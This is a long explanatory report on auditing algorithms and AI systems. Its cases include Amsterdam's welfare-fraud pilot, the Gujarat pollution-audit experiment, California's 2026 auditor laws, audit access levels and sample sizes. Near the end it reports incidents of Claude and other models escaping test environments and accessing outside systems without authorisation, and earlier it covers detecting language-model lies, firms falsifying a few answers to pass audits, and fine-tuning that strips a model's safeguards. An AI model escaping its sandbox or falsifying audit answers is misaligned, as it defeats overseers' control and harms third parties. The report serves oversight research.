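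Lighthouse plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the training data and the city's threshold. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation, and the city had set its threshold too low. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

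A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, is more favourable. According to the summary, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is better supported because they published figures for each group, while the summary gives none. The two accounts of bias may be closer than they look, because a pilot of this size can raise a serious suspicion of bias without settling whether it exists. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

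The journalists also depended on Amsterdam for their data because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse found no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

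#### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and its benefits were unproven. The team wanted about another year to improve the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model didn't discriminate. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city council supported his decision in April 2024.

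Ending Smart Check removed one source of unfair treatment for women applying for benefits, but Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided the harder question of what to do about that bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

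### Which checks would have found the faults?

In three of the four main cases, the fault became public only after the system had affected many people. Amsterdam found its first problem before launch and the second during a limited pilot.

| System | Who found the fault? | What revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Care-programme algorithm | Outside researchers | Comparing scores with illness as well as cost |
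| Epic's first sepsis model | Researchers at a health system using it | Comparing alerts with local sepsis cases |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | The city's audit office, then the city and journalists | Examining the inputs, then testing their effects |
| Smart Check | The city's own team | Checking flagged applications group by group |

Internal auditors could have found all four faults, because each organisation had, or could have collected, the necessary data, but they often didn't ask the right question. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists behind the care-programme algorithm may not have realised how unequal access would distort a prediction of cost. In Rotterdam, somebody had written a suitable test, but nobody ran it. Michigan's test of Epic's model was arguably also an internal audit, because the researchers worked for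 an organisation that used the model, but they were independent of the vendor and free to publish.

A certificate would have helped only if the certifier had tested for the right outcome in the setting where the system was used. A certifier that accepted cost as the goal could have approved the care-programme algorithm. One that relied on Epic's own test results could have approved a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan. The PIP scandal showed the danger of approving documents without testing the product, but Smart Check shows that even tests on real past applications may not predict results after launch. Deloitte's approval wasn't a certificate, but a certificate issued then would have had the same weakness. To be useful, it would have had to expire unless the pilot confirmed the earlier results.

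Registry entries did even less. Rotterdam's register included the fraud model, as the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, but a description of a model doesn't reveal how differently it treats men and women. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check was more detailed but ended up misleading. Its automatic English translation, *Researchworthiness*, still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but doesn't mention the pilot's results.

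A registry that linked audit findings to product versions could have corrected that entry and alerted other hospitals to Michigan's findings about Epic's model. But hospitals would still have had to act on the findings. Four years after the Michigan results appeared in a leading medical journal and received wide press coverage, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version. Some may have had good local results, since that version did much better at some sites than others, but patients can't know whether theirs did without published local tests.

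## Does it matter who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor?

The Michigan researchers who exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model didn't work for Epic, so Epic couldn't replace them. Most outside auditors don't have that protection. Employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring tools, and large platforms choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act. An auditor who reports faults may lose the client. FTI reported faults and lost X as a client, though X may have had other reasons for the change.

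A reputation for leniency can also win an auditor future clients if companies shop around for a favourable report. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed evidence from other industries and found this pattern in vehicle testing. Drivers who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones and were less likely to return to emissions testing stations that had given their cars a bad result.

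A client can also influence an audit by controlling its scope and who can read the report. HireVue, a hiring software vendor, set the scope of its audit by the consultancy ORCAA, and readers of the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped frame the questions for its own audit. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's check of its own product if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has to do little afterwards.

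### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different arrangements change what auditors report comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards, since audit firms needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

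In practice, the system worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly selected about half of 473 plants and changed the rules for those plants' 2009 and 2010 audits.

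| Change | How it worked | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant | Plants could no longer shop for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed pay from a common pool | Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from funds raised for the study | Pay covered the cost of measuring and didn't depend on pleasing the plant |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Auditors who invented figures risked discovery |
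| Accuracy bonus, in the second year only | The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest 40,000 or 35,000 | Honest measurement now paid better |

#### False reports

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated some measurements there too, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

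Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some false reporting continued, since particle readings still clustered suspiciously below the limit, though much less than before. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't alone explain the improvement.

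#### Pollution

The plants with the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network the four economists belong to, reports a reduction of 28%.

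Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered a plant's power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly too high. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimate falls to 0.11, although the researchers have good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

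#### Which change mattered?

The plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depended on one another. For example, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the figures if there had been no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable without random assignment.

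The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results could weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since then.

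### Would the same reforms work for algorithms?

The same conflict of interest arises when an employer or a platform hires its own auditor, because it has the same power as a factory owner. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for third-party audits, though they caution that their results may not apply elsewhere.

Measurement is harder to transfer to algorithm audits. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it at the same outlet a few days later. Auditors of algorithms often have to choose the test themselves, so repeat checks would work best where the test is already fixed. New York City could give a second auditor the same applicant records and check whether the impact ratios match. A second auditor could also run a saved version of the hospital's ranking tool on the same patients.

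Such checks would expose invented data and faulty calculations, both of which New York's audits have contained. But they would not reveal that the auditor had chosen a bad question. A second auditor who tested the care-programme algorithm against cost would get the same reassuring result as the first.

Gujarat's auditors also needed only about a day per visit, whereas an auditor may need a long time to understand how data moves through a large platform. Randomly reassigning auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to learn a lot about each client.

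Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator had ordered the electricity or water cut off at about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Local Law 144 doesn't penalise a bad result, so a more honest audit might change the published number without leading anyone to change the tool.

### Remedies that leave the client in charge

Financial regulators have mostly let companies choose and pay their auditors while trying to limit the conflict of interest this creates. The three main methods are rotating auditors, restricting their consultancy work and having an oversight board supervise them.

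#### Rotation

Rotation requires companies to change auditors after a set period, so the auditor has less to gain from keeping the client happy. There is some evidence that familiarity makes auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

The evidence that compulsory rotation helps is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American audit firms to change the partner who leads an audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms as well, but the proposal failed. One study found few benefits from changing partners, except that companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes.

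Gujarat is also a discouraging example for term limits, because its old system already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant. The Digital Services Act allows ten. Under either limit, the client must find a new auditor but can choose another lenient one, and the departing auditor takes its knowledge of the system with it.

#### Restrictions on consultancy

An audit firm that hopes to sell other services to a client could lose more than the audit fee if it displeases the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Later studies suggest the problem is not limited to Enron. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them, and emissions testing stations with more to sell to drivers passed more cars that should have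 failed. But one study of expert reports for takeover targets found no such loss of quality.

Banning auditors from selling consultancy removes this temptation but not the one created by the audit fee. A ban would affect many AI auditors, since some of those interviewed about New York's law also sell advice on responsible AI.

#### An oversight board

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still hire their auditors, but an auditor who is lenient to please a client now risks being punished by the PCAOB.

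One study found that auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those it wasn't allowed to inspect. The second group typically audited foreign companies, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, inspecting auditors could work better for algorithms than only repeating their measurements. An inspector can ask why an auditor chose a particular test, and might have questioned the use of cost as a measure of illness.

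Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which could decide whether to require rotation, forbid consultancy and punish auditors who break the rules. They would also go further than American financial regulation by having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or by paying auditors from a central fund. In Europe, accreditation bodies already supervise certifiers, but the client still picks the certifier.

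### When should the government do the audit itself?

A public inspector doesn't need the audited company's business. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes to examine when governments use their own inspectors. Eight are American and cover aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

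Public bodies tend to do more of the work under these conditions:

- a failure could seriously harm outsiders
- the risks are poorly understood
- checking a company's claims is expensive
- the auditor needs sensitive information
- a few companies dominate the market

In aviation, public officials help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors. There are too many different devices for officials to test each one, and the potential harm is relatively low.

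Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to the most advanced AI models. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when those tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

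The study doesn't cover products such as the hospital's ranking tool, but the same reasoning would probably favour private auditors with public supervision. Many vendors sell such tools to many hospitals, and testing them doesn't usually require access to state secrets. A government inspector could still step in after a serious complaint.

Stein and colleagues compared how governments divide the work but didn't measure whether the audits were effective, so the comparison can't show which division works best. They assumed that a regime works well if its auditors suit the risks. Some of their measures are also rough, such as using the number and length of technical standards to judge how well people understand a risk.

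Stein and colleagues estimate that public inspection of advanced AI could also require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction such as the United States. They scaled the staff of other regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The results for individual regimes ranged from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, so the estimate mainly shows that a small team would not be enough if the government treated AI like aviation or nuclear power.

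### What did California enact?

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The final version of SB 813 passed the state Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate without opposition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, names the policy group Fathom as the bill's source. The table compares the two laws, using the texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

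| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations | A public register of AI auditors |
| Deadline | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
| Who needs it? | Only auditors who want the designation | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, at market rates, if payment doesn't depend on the result | Yes, if the pay is reasonable |
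| What can end an auditor's status? | The agency must write procedures covering matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity | Any violation of the law, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it |

California's Government Operations Agency is responsible for both. Neither law changes who chooses the auditor or requires routine repeat checks, so together they are more like a licensing scheme than like the Gujarat reforms.

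#### Independent verification organisations

To qualify under SB 813, an auditor must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable ways to measure them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

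SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or have an audit. This avoids the compulsory audits that the software trade association BSA considers premature, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited.

Early versions of the law gave companies a strong reason to seek certification. At first, certification would have been a defence against liability in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change weakens the incentive to get audited, but it also makes a lenient auditor less valuable to companies, because a favourable report does not shift the burden of proof to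 the victim.

#### The register of auditors

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 instead referred to whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final wording fits a review of a hospital's procedures for monitoring its ranking tool, but it is less clear whether a direct test of the tool's error rates would count.

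Auditors must register their qualifications, the laws they audit against and a description of their procedures, from which they can remove trade secrets. The state will publish this information with a warning that registration isn't an endorsement. Members of the public can report misconduct.

The independence rules forbid auditors from assessing their own work or having interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They don't ban all consultancy for the same client. People working on an audit can't negotiate for a job with the client until the audit is over, and anyone who was responsible for the subject of an audit while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

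AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. Such disclosure would have been useful in several audits of large platforms. But the report goes to the client, and nobody has to publish it. The law also lets the agency investigate after a complaint but doesn't require it to inspect auditors regularly. New York's experience suggests that complaints may be rare. Under AB 1405, the people best placed to complain may be an auditor's own staff, and the law protects employees who report violations.

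Licensed accountants must register, but they can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the new ones. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Accounting firms already dominate audits of large platforms, so some of the largest AI auditors in California could answer mainly to a regulator whose expertise is in accounting.

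### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

Independence rules can disqualify the people who know most about a system. Developers employ many of the relevant specialists, and an engineer who has just left a company may understand its models better than any outsider. The rules can also limit the choice of audit firm. Three accounting firms dominate platform audits. If a large platform buys tax advice from one and has already used another for the maximum number of years, a strict ban on auditors selling other services to their clients would leave it with only one of the three. That firm could charge more and would have little reason to improve.

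California's lawmakers loosened some restrictions of this kind before passing AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. This makes auditing a more attractive career for engineers, but it also gives auditors who hope to work for a client soon a reason to be lenient.

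The shortage is a good argument against long waiting periods and frequent rotation, but a weaker one against changing who assigns, pays and checks auditors. The Gujarat reforms made existing firms report more truthfully without disqualifying anyone, and in both years certified auditors offered to do more audits than there were plants in the scheme. This suggests that a regulator can make auditors more independent without losing experienced ones. But the Gujarat firms already had the necessary skills, so the experiment doesn't show that better pay would quickly produce new AI specialists.

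To finance a common fund, Gujarat's revised scheme charges plants a fixed price for their audits. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees for auditing advanced AI.

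## How much access and data does an auditor need?

Even an independent auditor can miss a fault if the vendor reveals too little or the data cover too few people. How much access and data an auditor needs depends on the fault they are looking for.

### Four levels of access

An auditor with black-box access to the hospital's ranking tool can submit patient records and see only who gets a home visit. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score behind each decision. White-box access exposes the whole model, including its weights and intermediate calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documents, the developer's own test results and help from its staff.

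| Access | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can't reveal by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Equally ill patients from two groups get places at different rates | One group's scores cluster just below the cut-off |
| Outputs with scores | That clustering, which a small change in the cut-off would turn into a large gap | Which internal calculations produce the low scores |
| Full inspection of the model | The model has learned to infer ethnicity from other details | The vendor trained the model to predict cost instead of illness |
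| Training data, documents and staff | That choice of cost as the target | How the finished model ranks a particular group |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would make a mistake more likely. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are still imperfect.

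*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* nevertheless makes black-box access the minimum for any audit. Models trained on the same data can behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. But such tests don't show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. For example, around 2017 Facebook's feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

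These positions are compatible because the minimum for every audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. However, none of the four levels necessarily includes records of what later happened to people. Researchers used such records to expose flaws in the care-programme algorithm and Epic's sepsis model, and didn't need to inspect either model's code.

### When does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much each resource contributes. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internals the networks could access, how many queries they could make and how large they were. Cen also co-wrote the earlier case for black-box access.

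The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average outputs in 1,650 simple models. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This is unsurprising because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the model's internal layers added about another 0.11, so the average with full access was still only about 0.69.

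The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The auditing networks reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no access to the internal layers. They reached 0.92 with one internal layer and only 100 examples, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 examples. But the average for networks with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the researchers tested them on new kinds of lies. More data or deeper access sometimes made these results worse, perhaps because the networks had learned features specific to the lies they trained on.

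The experiments support matching an auditor's access to the question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men should usually ask for more applicants' records before asking for the tool's weights. An auditor who suspects false answers needs either deeper access to the model or independent records to compare the answers with. The exact figures are less useful, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. The charts comparing combinations of resources also show the best of 64 runs, which makes every combination look better than it typically was.

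### How many people does a test need?

Suppose a hiring tool really does select 50% of men and 40% of women. Auditors often want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. If the selection rates are *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

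The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. If the tool selects 5% of men and 4% of women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,700 people per group because the gap is 1 percentage point instead of 10.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each of two equal groups | Total applicants needed if the disadvantaged group makes up 2% |
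|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 | About 9,600 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | About 6,700 | About 155,000 |

A small employer that selects about one applicant in 20 and gets 200 applications a year would need more than 60 years to collect enough data. Even the department store with 100 men and 100 women has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 40%. If it observes exactly those rates, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point advantage for women to a 24-point disadvantage. An auditor could correctly report "no significant difference", but the store couldn't conclude from this that its tool was fair.

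*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small to provide any statistical proof. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, or 6.25%. That is above the usual 5% limit, so even the worst possible result for those four people wouldn't be significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment with a built-in gap of 15 percentage points. The test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120.

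Medical audits can need data on even more people. To compare how often a sepsis model misses cases in two groups, an auditor can use only the patients who had sepsis. At Michigan Medicine, about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so finding 385 cases per group would take about 5,800 stays per group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, warn that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features or that the group was too small, and the printed result doesn't show which.

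New York's rules refer to statistically significant results, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules don't define what that requires. A clearer rule would require auditors to publish the size of each group, the range of plausible values and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends similar reporting and treating groups that are too small as unresolved. The auditor could then collect more data, combine groups or examine how the system reaches its decisions.

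With black-box access, the auditor can also copy an applicant's record, change only the sex and compare the scores, as journalists did with Rotterdam's fraud model. This test doesn't require thousands of applicants, but it can miss indirect discrimination. For example, the tool may penalise career breaks, which stay the same when only the sex is changed.

### Passing a test without being fair

A firm that knows which cases an auditor will check can improve only those. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025) describes how Meta handled scam advertisements in Japan. Regulators there searched Meta's public advertisement library as a simple test of its efforts against fraud. Meta's staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. They soon found none for four days in a row, and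 a prominent legislator praised the decline. Meta denies misleading anyone and says it also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The removals protected some users, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of the remaining advertisements.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm can pass an audit by falsifying only a few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a firm 400 records, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap in selection rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Each false answer can shift one group's rate by half a point, so the firm could pass with two false answers and leave its decisions about real customers unchanged.

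The auditor can include some cases for which it already knows the system's real answers, perhaps from customers. But if the firm falsifies only two of 400 answers, the auditor would catch it less than a quarter of the time, even with 50 such cases. Godinot and colleagues would therefore make the firm answer a much larger set, such as 2,000 records, and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random 400, using encryption to hide which ones it chose. The firm has to falsify enough answers to pass even if the draw is unfavourable.

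In calculations using data on credit, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The advantage could be smaller in practice. The calculations assume the firm gives enough false answers to be likely to pass, but a firm willing to take more risk might give fewer. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known cases.

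Encryption also wouldn't stop a firm from answering the whole set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The auditor needs live data to catch that. For the ranking tool, the auditor could take last month's rankings from the hospital without notice and compare them with the vendor's answers for the same patients. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests also comparing the answers with what an auditor who understands the task would expect from a plausible model.

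Live records can mislead too. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that full access to a model proves little if the audited organisation could have altered the evidence. Storing a log's digital fingerprint independently makes later changes detectable, but the log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. Otherwise, an auditor could verify a month of rankings without realising that the file omitted weekend admissions.

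### Sharing a model without leaking it

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and training data may contain patient records. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research that used it to extract training data. The law also sets limits. California's privacy act doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and European data protection law requires measures such as audits to be necessary and proportionate.

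These risks don't justify refusing all deeper access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to let auditors study a model without taking a copy:

- The auditor sends analyses to the developer's servers and gets back the results but not the weights.
- The developer provides a mock model and mock data, on which the auditor prepares tests to run later on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

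Remote analysis is convenient, but a series of detailed answers can let someone reconstruct the model. Designing a system that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. The auditor also depends on the developer to run the tests honestly, as the journalists who examined Smart Check depended on Amsterdam's officials. A secure room gives the auditor more freedom but requires more travel and time.

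Confidentiality agreements can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater leak risk than auditors because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. An agreement that protects the weights can still allow error rates to be published. The audit report should state what access the auditor had, so that readers can tell a thorough inspection from a few hundred queries.

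### Researchers without an invitation

Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can require large platforms to give data to outside "vetted researchers". These researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The rules also provide for secure processing spaces, according to law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*. The system is new, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting in May to help launch the first requests.

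Journalists without a research institution behind them can't use this route. The AI Act has no equivalent even for academics, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). A university team could therefore request data about a video platform's recommendations but would have no similar right to data about the hospital's ranking tool. Hartmann and colleagues want to extend access to civil society and to high-risk systems.

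Researchers who test a product without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a promise to protect people who follow certain rules.

HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action against the researchers. The promise doesn't bind anyone else, such as a hospital whose vendor has adopted the safe harbour.

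American law gives auditors only partial protection. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department decided in 2022 to stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the copyright exemptions for studying protected systems as limited.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers who follow published rules from lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection from suspension matters because a company can end a study without going to court by closing the researcher's account. Invited auditors can negotiate similar terms, though *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this can make agreements more complex and expensive.

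### When the system changes

An update in the middle of an audit can muddle the results. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, so the results described a mixture of versions.

Some laws require a new check when a system changes. The EU AI Act will require one after substantial modifications, and Canadian departments must update their assessments both on a schedule and after changes. New York requires an audit every year but not after a change, so if a vendor updated a hiring tool a week after its audit, employers could rely on the old results for months.

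The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards. A sensible minimum would be to rerun a standard set of black-box tests after every update. This takes relatively little work because the tests can be reused even if the developer has rebuilt the model, as long as its inputs and outputs keep the same form. Some test cases should be new and secret each time, or the vendor could learn to pass them. If the results change, the auditor can ask for deeper access and compare saved copies of the old and new versions.

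A model can also become less accurate without an update, for instance when a hospital starts treating different patients. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up small changes in the gap between groups and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In their simulated data, the same threshold caused false alarms in some patient samples and missed real changes in others. The monitor's mistakes depended much more on the sample than on the disease. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using its own patients and check it again when its patient population changes.

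## How are the developers of frontier AI models audited?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have no single use for an auditor to test, and they can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who examined only the finished products would have had no reason to look at how the companies ran these tests.

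### Why audit the whole company?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the rest. Suppose an auditor's tests show that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The developer's staff may still be using a version without that safeguard, and a thief may be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server. Managers may also have overruled the safety team to release the chatbot on time, and could do so again with a more dangerous model. To find these problems, the auditor has to examine the company's computers, security and decisions as well as its models.

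Under the proposal, auditors verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company spent two days testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and still conclude that two days was far too short.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud
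- unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting critical files
- theft or sabotage of models and data
- harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence

The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, or did little harm. It deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

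### Four levels of assurance

A three-week check and a three-year investigation can both end in a favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
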